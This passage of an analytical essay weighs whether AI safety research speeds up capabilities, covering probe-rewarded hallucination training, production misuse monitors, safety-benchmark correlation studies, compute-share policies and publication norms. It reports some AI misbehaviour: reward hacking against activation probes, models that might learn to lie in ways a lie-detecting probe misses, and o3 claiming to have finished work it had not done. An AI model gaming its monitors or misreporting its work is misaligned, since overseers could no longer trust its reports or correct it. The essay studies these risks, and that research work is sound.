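A model rewarded by a probe on its own activity might learn to change that activity while still writing false statements. To guard against this form of reward hacking, the team ran the probes during training on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The new model could therefore improve its score only by changing what it wrote.

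In use, the trained model wrote 32 possible repairs for each suspect claim. The system chose between retraction and correction by majority vote, picked the repair with the highest probe score and inserted it into the answer before Gemma continued.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma model. For every 100 false claims the original made, the trained model alone made 10 fewer. Inserting repairs into the answers prevented another 35, partly because later sentences no longer built on earlier mistakes. The repairs themselves removed about 13 more, which left 42.

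Much of this did not depend on the training. When the team gave the original Gemma the same error detector and inserted its untrained repairs, hallucinations fell by roughly 31%. The detector found only 56% of the false claims, and about 15% of its alarms were mistaken. Of the errors the detector found, the trained model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and handled the rest badly.

General ability hardly changed. The model's score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but rose from 72.3 to 73.0 on a set of school mathematics problems and from 26.3 to 27.3 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers without inserted repairs, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, so it had not just become more cautious. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, this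 was a safety improvement with almost no capabilities externality.

But it may make a product more useful, because customers want fewer false statements and the frequency of errors limits which jobs a company can give to a model. The experiment also made feedback much cheaper. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing the rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a developer using Gemini on the budget for the whole run would complete only three to five steps.

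Like rubrics, the method might extend reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can't check. When Prasad's team used probes to choose among 256 repairs by the untrained Gemma, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma chose by rating them in words. The model's internal activity evidently contained information that its ratings didn't. The team now hopes to use probes to reduce flattery, and to shorten code and reasoning without hurting performance. A probe that could judge research plans would be much more useful, but nobody knows whether one can be trained.

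The results call for caution because Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini rates highly. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand. In rare cases, a series of repairs caused the rest of an answer to degenerate. The experiment covered only one kind of error, in a model much smaller than frontier models, and the developer still needs a strong judge to label examples for the probes.

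### The objection to selling it

Some people in AI safety call training on internal signals "the most forbidden technique". One objection critics raised to Goodfire's plan was that it would help the leading companies build more powerful models. A critic on LessWrong couldn't see how investors expected to earn more than a billion dollars from Goodfire except through frontier training, and thought one of those companies would likely buy it eventually.

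McGrath answered that frontier developers would be terrible customers because there are only a few of them and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. He said the work is also close to what these companies already do well, so they would have a strong incentive to learn the method and do without Goodfire. He added that Goodfire was not trying to build self-improving superintelligence.

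But McGrath would not promise to turn frontier developers away. He wanted to be able to sell them monitoring tools, which he thought were almost certainly harmless, and to offer them a training method if Goodfire ever found one that was safe enough. He also thought it might make sense to sell methods that help with alignment and bring a small, limited gain in capability, such as methods for reducing hallucinations. That gain would be a form of spillover, and McGrath evidently considers some spillover acceptable.

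His commercial argument is reasonable but covers only sales. Goodfire published its hallucination method, so any frontier developer can use it without becoming a customer. If companies would rather copy such methods than buy them, as McGrath suggests, Goodfire could speed up their work without earning anything.

The other objection was that training on internal signals spoils interpretability as an independent check. Suppose a company has a probe that detects lies, and trains a model until the probe no longer detects any. The model may have become honest, or it may now lie in ways that the probe misses, and the company can't use the probe to find out which. For this reason, some researchers want to keep interpretability out of training and use it only to examine finished models. McGrath's essay attributes a plan of this kind to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

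McGrath took this seriously. He suggested using one set of tools for training, where they have to use little compute, and slower, more thorough ones for testing. He admitted that this would work less well if all the tools relied on the same assumptions about how models represent information, as the most successful ones do now. He said he would endorse such methods in a frontier training run only after someone found a strong solution to this problem.

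The hallucination experiment gives him some support. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activity as on the original model's, though Prasad and colleagues acknowledged that this might change with more training. Honest mistakes about facts are also an easier case than deliberate deception.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on induction heads, defended research on these methods. He argued that developers always train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are more fragile than others. He was more worried about repeatedly retraining a probe while the model trains, since that could produce a model that no probe can read. He also doubted that interpretability was yet worth protecting as a final test, because he knew of no lie detector he trusted.

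One of his opponents replied that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because companies will use a method that seems to stop reward hacking if nobody has shown that it hides the problem. Nanda thought independent researchers could easily run the experiments that might show this, and considered them a high priority.

Nanda said he would be very surprised if frontier developers soon started using models' internal activity in training, because their training systems are highly optimised and changing them would be a massive pain. Others in the discussion disagreed, at least about a method like Goodfire's. A developer could run each answer through a model once more, apply the probe and add its score to the reward, which one participant estimated would take a few days to build. Nanda conceded that this version would be fairly annoying rather than very annoying, but still expected companies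 to avoid the extra complexity unless the gain was significant. RLHF is also a precedent, because its reward model is close to being a probe on a language model's final layer.

The difficulty of using these methods therefore limits acceleration mainly while the gains are small, since a company that expected a large improvement would accept a few weeks of engineering. The technical obstacles may also be shrinking. In February 2026, Goodfire described how it had collected internal activity from a model with a trillion parameters. In the podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell demonstrated live steering of a model of that size, changing its internal activity as it wrote.

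### Monitors in production

Companies already use internal activity to monitor models they have released. This monitoring does not require changes to how the model is trained. The model produces its internal activity anyway, and a probe needs only a small calculation to check it for signs of misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon. Nanda thought these misuse probes were the only important use of internal activity demonstrated so far. The podcast episode with Deng and Bissell also covers a production deployment at the Japanese company Rakuten.

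Anthropic has moved further in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that its interpretability team was shifting its focus from explaining neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. He wrote that complete explanations had proved difficult, but that the team was making good progress on translating models' internal activity into readable text. Tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda's team has made a similar change, which he explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and now prefers problems where researchers can test their progress on today's models.

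The most obvious commercial benefit is lower cost. A probe can check every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones to a large model. If it passes on 2%, and each review costs as much as writing the original answer, monitoring adds a little over 2% to the cost of running the model. Having the large model review everything would add 100%. Prasad and colleagues cite several recent studies of such combinations. Their own 90-fold saving shows how much cheaper probes can be, but they measured it in training, not in a production monitor.

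Cheaper monitoring could bring a release forward, as chain-of-thought monitoring could, even though it doesn't make a model more capable. More accurate probes could also make a product more attractive by blocking fewer harmless requests. Lindsey's caution about reliability suggests that developers have not yet based many release decisions on monitors of internal activity alone. That could change if the work Anthropic now favours succeeds within its 18 months.

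### Promised and measured gains

The gains that researchers have measured are much smaller than those that supporters hoped for and critics feared.

| Use | Hoped-for effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | Transformer quality at much lower cost | 20% less training computation for a 335-million-parameter model, in the experiment by Poli and colleagues |
| Training | Far more learning from the same data and computation | 10% fewer hallucinations from the trained model alone and 58% with the full system, with similar general test scores, in the experiment by Prasad and colleagues |
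| Production monitors | Cheaper oversight and earlier releases | No direct gain in capability |

The figure for Hyena is the only one in the table that is easy to convert into time. If training becomes twice as efficient every year, a 20% saving is worth about four months of progress. Frontier developers would have gained those four months only if they had adopted Hyena, the saving had held for models hundreds of times larger, and nobody else had found an equally good saving. Even then, interpretability would account for only part of the gain. Its actual contribution to the speed of frontier AI progress by this route was probably close to zero.

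Rewards that take little computation and work on tasks without an answer key are more likely to change this than new architectures are. Prasad and colleagues showed that such rewards can reduce one kind of error in a small model. Testing whether they also raise general ability would require training a near-frontier model with and without them on varied open-ended work, using the same amount of computation and a judge that had no part in training the probes.

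## Estimates of the total effect

The cases so far concern particular methods. Spillover can also be estimated for safety research as a whole, based on how many people do it. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, Christiano wrote that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because each additional researcher contributes less and progress also depends on computing power. People who aren't trying to advance capabilities should add less.

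Christiano called this a rough argument and said the facts of a particular case should take priority over it. He gave no formula, but a simple one reproduces his reasoning and shows which assumption matters most.

### A worked illustration

The numbers here are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose *C* researchers work on capabilities and *S* work on safety, and the average safety researcher adds a fraction *e* of what the average capability researcher adds to capabilities. Suppose also that progress rises with the square root of total effort, so doubling the number of researchers makes it about 41% faster. Safety research then speeds up progress by

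√((*C* + *eS*) / *C*) − 1

In a group of 100 researchers with 10 in safety, *C* is 90 and *S* is 10. If *e* is 0.1, the ten safety researchers together add as much as one capability researcher, so total effort rises from 90 to 91 and progress is about 0.6% faster. Each year of work at that rate brings later milestones forward by two days. If *e* is 1, effort rises from 90 to 100, progress is 5.4% faster, and each year of work brings later milestones forward by almost three weeks.

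With the square root, 10% more capability researchers would add 4.9%, but Christiano guessed 3%. His guess corresponds to a power of about 0.31 instead of 0.5, which lowers the two results to 0.3% and 3.3%. His claim of "less than 1%" holds if *e* is below about 0.18 with the square root, or below about 0.29 with a power of 0.31.

People disagree far more about *e*. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* guessed that it was about 0.1, but thought that others in the safety community put it closer to 1, or even 10 for good alignment work. The share of researchers working on safety is also uncertain, and the same commenter considered 1% and 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The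 table shows how much faster progress would be under each combination, assuming square-root returns.

| Safety share of research | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 6% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 5.4% | 45% |

These figures probably overstate the effect on when powerful AI arrives, because research is the only source of progress in the formula. The commenter attributed less than 30% of progress toward powerful AI to capability research, and the rest to better chips, experience with products, and people gaining skills.

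The commenter also compared the harm from spillover with the benefit of safety research. They counted speeding up capabilities by a month as ten times as harmful as an extra month of safety research is good, because the speedup takes a month away from everything that helps the world prepare for AI, and safety research is only part of that. With *e* at 0.1 and 1 to 10% of researchers in safety, the harm is 1 to 10% of the benefit. After further corrections, including the one for chips and products, the commenter settled on about 1%.

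On that estimate, safety researchers should rarely turn down a good project because of spillover. The commenter guessed that avoiding 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as harmful as cutting all safety work by 30%. But the commenter accepted that spillover would be worth thinking about if *e* were 1, and a major consideration in choosing projects if *e* were 10.

### When one success outweighs the average

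The main objection is that research varies widely in value. In the 2023 discussion, a critic told Christiano that some of the most valuable ideas in AI seemed to come from safety researchers, citing Christiano's early work on human feedback as a prime example. If so, we can learn little about the total effect from the typical safety project.

Suppose that 99 out of 100 safety researchers each add 5% as much to capabilities as an average capability researcher, and that the last one has an idea worth as much as the work of 100 capability researchers. If safety still makes up 10% of the field, the formula gives a speed-up of 0.3% without that idea. With it, the average *e* rises to about 1.05 and the speed-up to 5.7%. A random sample of ten of these researchers would have a 90% chance of missing the one with the idea.

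Capability research is uneven too, and its average includes successes such as the transformer, so the objection doesn't show that *e* is high. But it does show that nobody can estimate *e* from ordinary projects, and that any estimate of the total depends heavily on a few disputed cases. For example, Habryka's lowest estimate for ChatGPT alone, eight weeks, equals about 28 years of spillover at 0.6% a year.

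The critic also expected interpretability to inspire better model designs, and cited H3 as an example. Christiano replied that AI researchers of all kinds had plenty of clever ideas, and that the field consistently overrated such ideas compared with spending more on larger models. He thought safety-minded people had sped up AI almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner, especially through GPT-3. He didn't count that as spillover, because the people involved had deliberately pursued a capabilities advance.

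Critics who do count it get a much larger total. Some would also include the founding of AI companies by people worried about safety, in which case the safety community did a significant fraction of all capabilities work in the past decade. In the formula, this moves capability researchers from *C* to *S* and keeps their *e* at 1. This may be the right way to judge the community's record, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether to publish a paper on, say, calibration.

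Christiano and Hendrycks also disagreed in that discussion about what to count. Christiano thought that any work that made AI more reliable or honest in practice would have a large commercial effect, since unreliability kept companies from using AI in many applications. Hendrycks counted only general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and prediction. He accepted that safer systems are easier to sell, but thought this sped up dangerous AI very little compared with direct work on capabilities. The *e* of RLHF for GPT-4 would be near zero by Hendrycks's definition and much higher by Christiano's.

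### Which safety tests track capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked safety researchers to report how their methods affected general ability. Hendrycks later helped turn that idea into a large study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. The team wanted to identify safety benchmarks that make this easy because more capable models score better on them anyway.

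They first needed a single measure of capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and standardised each test so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that separates the models most:

capability score of model *i* = Σ *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ

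Here *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s standardised score on test *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test. This one score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model from Mistral, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

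ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the capability order A, B, C, D, E and the safety order B, A, C, E, D, four models differ by one place. The sum of the squares is 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings −100%.

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark at that level correlates with capability about as strongly as another capability test does. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. They also calculated each benchmark's correlation with training compute, for the models whose compute they could estimate. Higher scores indicate safer models on every benchmark in the table.

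| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgments | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by a model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
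| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

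Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked capability. These included both of the study's tests of alignment with human preferences, which supports the old complaint that people prefer smarter assistants. Ren and colleagues also criticized scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. They wrote that people increasingly used the term for process-based feedback and better mathematics scores, which fits the history of *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

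The Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error are both common measures of calibration, but the first had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the second only 20.1%. The Brier score includes a term for uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but this term adds a penalty of 0.24. For an equally well-calibrated model that is right 90% of the time, the penalty is only 0.09. A developer could therefore report better "calibration" just by training a more accurate model.

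### Why this is not evidence of spillover

The study compares finished models and does not trace the effects of any research project, so its high correlations don't show that safety research advances capabilities. If every safety researcher had stopped work in 2022, companies would still have trained larger models that knew more facts and did better on TruthfulQA, and the correlation would still have been high. The close match with training compute suggests that scaling explains much of the result. If so, capability research improved the safety scores, which is the reverse of spillover.

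A low correlation also doesn't rule out spillover. If every developer adopts a safety method that improves its models' capabilities by the same amount, the ranking of the models and the correlation stay the same. To detect the effect, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the method, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-4 exams before and after RLHF.

The study is still relevant to the total because it casts doubt on who belongs in *S*. Ren and colleagues observed that people tend to treat work from safety teams or well-known safety researchers as safety research by default, even when it closely resembles ordinary capabilities work. Suppose that three of the ten safety researchers in the earlier illustration are really doing capabilities research, with an *e* of 1, while the other seven have an *e* of 0.1. The average *e* is then 0.37, and the speed-up is 2.0% instead of 0.6%.

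Two follow-ups in 2026 used newer models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, although the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The broad findings were the same for models released before and after October 2024. Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so these tests measured something that capability alone didn't explain.

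Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions to see why a benchmark might track capability. BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, includes a question that describes a man and a woman going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or just because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, so a company can raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning.

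*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Their accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the team had tested just nine models. On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models. Such correlations evidently depend on the scoring rule and the choice of models, which is another reason not to convert them into an estimate of *e*.

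### A minimum share of compute for safety

By 2026, some policy designers needed a figure for spillover and had to assume one. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, soon after an open letter on pacing AI development. The paper proposes several ways for the US government to slow down the most advanced AI. One is to require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities.

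Companies would have an incentive to label capability research as safety research. The group expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and thinks a regulator would find it very hard to tell them apart, partly because the companies know much more about their own work. It proposes requiring companies to publish the results of all work done with the safety compute, along with the code, except for approved omissions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors inside the company would only have to check that it had published the work.

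Requiring publication can also hurt safety research, because companies that have to reveal too much may keep their best models and production code out of safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant. The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that it would do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until the research produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to 25%.

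To forecast the effect of the full proposal, the AI Futures Project assumed that the 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. That is an *e* of 0.2, counting compute instead of people. It would double the effective effort on capabilities from 5% to 10%, which, with square-root returns, would make progress 41% faster than without spillover. In a field where safety has a 10% share, the same *e* speeds up progress by only about 1.1%. The effect is much larger under the proposal because safety research would be five times as large as capability research.

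The policy would still slow AI down considerably. If companies now spend 50% of their compute on capabilities and 5% on safety, then by the square-root formula, progress under the proposal would run at 44% of its present speed with spillover and 32% without it. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because the AI Futures Project made its own forecasts with a more detailed model. Publication also does not prevent unintended spillover, since every competitor can read about a better training method that an honest safety project happens to find.

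### Gan's model of a safety rule

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how a regulator should divide a company's compute among capability research (initially 50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). The scenario follows an example from the AI Futures Project, in which AI goes from automating all programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The regulator tries to reduce that chance without delaying any stage of progress by more than 12 months or reducing customers' service by more than a set amount. In the main case, that amount is about two months of the service they would have received during the 18 months.

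Progress in the model rises with the square root of the compute spent on capabilities, as in the illustration above. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk from then on. In some versions, safety research also advances capabilities, and progress compared with the starting split is

√((*x* + 0.2*s*) / (*x*₀ + 0.2*s*₀))

where *x* and *s* are the shares for capability and safety research, and *x*₀ and *s*₀ are their starting values of 50% and 5%.

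The regulator has to commit to fixed shares of compute before knowing whether there is any spillover or how productive safety research is. Gan searched for the rule that would do least badly across 13 possibilities. If customers can immediately use the compute that capability research frees up after the 18 months, the best rule leaves capability research at 50% and raises safety to 14.5%, taking the increase entirely from customers' share. If there is spillover, this makes capability progress about 1.8% faster than under the starting split. If customers can't use the freed compute, faster completion is worth less to them, and the best rule cuts capability research to 41% and sets safety at 14%.

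The table shows the chance of catastrophe. The rows for a regulator who knows about the spillover follow from Gan's figures for how far each fixed rule falls short of the best choice.

| Rule | No spillover | Spillover of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Customers can use freed compute: fixed rule | 58.1% | 58.7% |
| Customers can use freed compute: regulator knows | 58.1% | 53.2% |
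| Customers can't use it: fixed rule | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Customers can't use it: regulator knows | 55.2% | 51.6% |

Under a fixed rule, spillover raises the risk by less than one percentage point, because capabilities arrive slightly sooner and safety knowledge has less time to build up. But a regulator who knew about the spillover could get the risk several points lower than would be possible without spillover. Faster progress gives customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose, so the regulator can move more compute into safety and still stay within the limit.

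Gan finds that spillover makes a lower risk attainable, which critics of safety research would not expect. The result depends on how Gan set up the model. The regulator controls the only company, so there are no rivals to respond to its progress or copy its published research. The danger also ends once AI outperforms top experts. In a version where the danger continues at its full rate after that point, the first fixed rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

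Gan's 0.2 is the same ratio as the AI Futures Project's 5% for 25%. Both are assumptions rather than estimates from data on safety research. They are also not independent, since Gan took much of the scenario from the AI Futures Project and cites its warning that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities.

Measuring spillover would be valuable if the model is even roughly right. Gan calculated that, when customers could use the freed compute, the fixed rule would fall at most 5.9 percentage points short of the best choice in any of the 13 cases. Knowing in advance whether spillover existed would reduce this maximum shortfall to zero, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

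The AI Futures Project's alternative to compulsory publication could measure this. Auditors would check that a company used its safety compute for safety, and estimate how much the company would gain by applying any capability insights from that work to its frontier models. The government would then set the minimum share based on this spillover. Companies would first need better records, since Anthropic's 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels of one week's computing.

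## How the tradeoff changed what researchers did

Safety researchers had to decide how much to worry about spillover long before anyone tried to estimate its total effect. The worry influenced what they studied, what they published, where they worked and, by 2026, how fast they thought AI should advance. No published survey has measured how often it changed their decisions. The evidence is a few written policies, people's accounts of their own choices, and the public record of papers, jobs and signatures.

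### Which research to do

Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Buck Shlegeris (2022) of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research published *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. He complained that people were arguing about several questions at once, and he answered each one separately.

| Question | Shlegeris's answer |
|---|---|
| Is RLHF with unaided human raters a good plan for aligning powerful AI? | No. It is what a developer would do without trying very hard. |
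| Were the first RLHF papers worth writing? | They had some value, because starting early gives the method more time to mature. |
| Has RLHF work done great harm by making AI easier to sell? | He was unsure, but thought a notable speed-up quite plausible and probably bad. |
| Should safety researchers improve RLHF, for example by making it need fewer labels? | It probably helps alignment, but he normally advised against doing or funding it. |
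| Should they study methods that build on RLHF, such as giving raters AI assistance? | Yes. He expected much of the best alignment research to look like this. |

He thought that better RLHF would leave its two main problems unsolved. Raters can't reward good behaviour if they don't know which behaviour is good, and a model that wanted power could behave perfectly until it had a chance to seize power. He did see a benefit in making RLHF need fewer labels, since a developer could get a few thousand careful judgments from its best raters but not millions. But the same improvement might bring powerful AI sooner, so he thought people should do this work privately, or at least not promote it to raise money.

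A commenter asked why he treated the last two kinds of research so differently. The commenter argued that if RLHF needed fewer labels, experts with time to think could do the rating, which might help as much as several rounds of AI debate judged by hurried amateurs. The commenter added that methods that build on RLHF could also spill over into capabilities, guessing that Google was holding back its language models because they sometimes produced offensive text, and that adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, would help with that.

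The commenter's doubts proved reasonable. Constitutional AI appeared the same month and was the kind of research Shlegeris favoured, yet DeepSeek later used it to improve its own model. A researcher who followed his advice would have avoided some spillover but could still have invented one of the methods with the clearest spillover.

Research on how RLHF fails looked safer. In the discussion under Shlegeris's post, Sam Marks and two colleagues imagined a model with three tendencies, which produce text that is both true and persuasive, only true, or only persuasive. If raters can judge only persuasiveness, and the third tendency produces the most persuasive text, reinforcement learning shifts the model entirely towards that tendency. Choosing the most persuasive of many answers from the original model does less damage, because truth and persuasiveness still tend to go together in those answers.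 Marks doubted that this explained the failures people had seen, but the example shows how someone could study RLHF without making it work better.

Others did similar work at greater length. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* called Shlegeris's two categories too coarse and divided the problems further. In the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons described a paper that tried to state mathematically how deception could arise in RLHF. His group chose RLHF because companies were already using it in products such as ChatGPT, which also makes the findings useful to those companies. Once OpenAI knew that o3 claimed to have finished work it had not done, the company could train GPT-5 to do so less often. Research on failures is less likely to speed up capabilities directly, but a developer can use a good diagnosis to improve its product.

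Christiano continued to defend research on RLHF as groundwork for harder problems, though he had left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theory, according to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Habryka's recollections suggest that the two sides disagreed more about the facts than about whether spillover mattered. He wrote in the discussion of Christiano's essay that the main dispute in two years of arguments over RLHF had been whether it removed an obstacle to selling AI. People who thought RLHF didn't remove one had little reason to change research topics.

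Some researchers chose topics far from commercial AI for other reasons, including those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its theoretical work. The retrospective *What just happened?* recalls that in 2015 Nate Soares described MIRI's research as guided by what people would be unable to solve even if the problem were much simpler. The essay argues that trying to advance alignment faster than capabilities does not seem to have guided MIRI much.

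Nobody has counted how many safety researchers gave up work on RLHF because of spillover. If many did, their leaving made little visible difference to the method. Researchers with no particular safety aim published direct preference optimisation less than six months after Shlegeris gave his advice.

### Keeping results secret

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is a rare case of a safety company putting its secrecy rules in writing. The policy used "infohazard" to mean information that could make powerful AI arrive sooner. Conjecture expected its alignment research to produce such information by accident, and it did not trust a whole company to keep quiet. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%, and it falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%.

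The policy divided projects into three levels:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list could know about the project.
- **Private:** the project's members could share it with named groups, such as another safety organisation.
- **Public:** anyone could know.

At Conjecture, any new project that might conceivably advance capabilities started as secret. An "infohazard coordinator", at first chief executive Connor Leahy, had access to everything and needed a good reason to refuse a request for secrecy. A private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture was considering Christiano as one of these outsiders about half a year before it publicly attacked his defence of RLHF. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including senior managers, would lose their job.

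The obvious risk was in sharing code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. Conjecture also forbade staff to reveal that it was using, or even interested in, a published technique for faster training, because that might draw attention to the technique.

Conjecture acknowledged in the policy that secrecy would be hard on employees, many of whom were young immigrants who socialised mainly with their colleagues. Readers on LessWrong, where Conjecture also posted the policy, pointed out other problems. One expected projects to finish months late because researchers would have to wait for a busy coordinator to approve each new person. Another noticed that a secret would become harder to release as more people learned it. As with leaks, the probabilities multiply. If each member independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to release a result, five members will all agree 77% of the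 time, but 20 members only 36% of the time. A third reader wanted less about procedure and more about how to tell whether an idea was dangerous.

Outsiders can't tell how much research Conjecture withheld or whether this delayed anything, because a policy of secrecy also hides the evidence of its effects. Conjecture did claim in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that silence had worked in one case. It wrote that a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason in writing) a few years before most of the field, and it thought this gap had drastically slowed progress.

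A commenter argued instead that the technique became popular when models became capable enough to benefit from it. The commenter said that people in AI companies had discussed it many times and that it was obvious to try on mathematics problems. If so, the silence delayed almost nothing. Conjecture replied that earlier publicity would still have made models more impressive and attracted investment sooner. That may be true, but the commenter's explanation better fits DeepSeek's later finding that training for written reasoning helped mainly larger models.

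In the replies to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture said it was worried about accidental spillover from safety work, but worried more about people who advanced capabilities on purpose and justified it as good for alignment. It thought money, prestige and excitement pushed people towards such justifications. The alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind said this didn't match his experience there or at an academic safety centre. A commenter who had joined OpenAI said they tried to avoid advancing capabilities where possible, and thought there was still room to do better.

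Another commenter thought faster progress had changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, and Conjecture put the change around GPT-2. So by 2023, both thought speeding up AI was harmful overall. The remaining dispute was over how much an individual researcher's choices could affect the pace of progress, and how much safety work was worth giving up to slow it.

### Should interpretability researchers publish?

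Interpretability was a harder case than faster training code because its findings might help both safety and capabilities, and nobody could be sure in advance which they would help more. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* encouraged researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance the frontier. Its author had long supported interpretability in public and still did. The essay proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share results freely and promise not to use them for capabilities. It accepted that secrecy would slow research, and its main aim was to get people to acknowledge the tradeoff.

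*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, from April 2023, concluded that no general rule would work and that the decision to publish should depend on how much a result helped alignment compared with capabilities. One respondent doubted that interpretability needed special caution, since it may be right in any field of AI to hold back a result that a researcher strongly suspects advances capabilities.

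Another participant answered that anyone trying to build powerful AI as fast as possible would do a lot of interpretability research and would want to hire people like Chris Olah, who leads this work at Anthropic. The participant also guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%. That figure now looks much too high for interpretability, which has probably contributed almost nothing to the speed of frontier progress so far.

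The debate also covered H3 and Hyena, two model designs that drew on research into induction heads. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judged that they would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, which has held up well. But the paper took them as proof that understanding models better can lead to better models, and concluded that most good interpretability research should not be published. Two designs that probably made little difference are weak support for such a strong conclusion. It makes more sense as a precaution against a future discovery, because nobody can withdraw a result after publishing it.

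A post on the Effective Altruism Forum went further, arguing that researchers should discuss almost any idea about AI only in private with people they trusted. The post acknowledged that no suitable private channel existed, and suggested that anyone who found it too hard to stay silent should stop thinking about AI. Others proposed more practical arrangements, such as small research groups, invitation-only workshops, and a website where authors choose who can read each paper.

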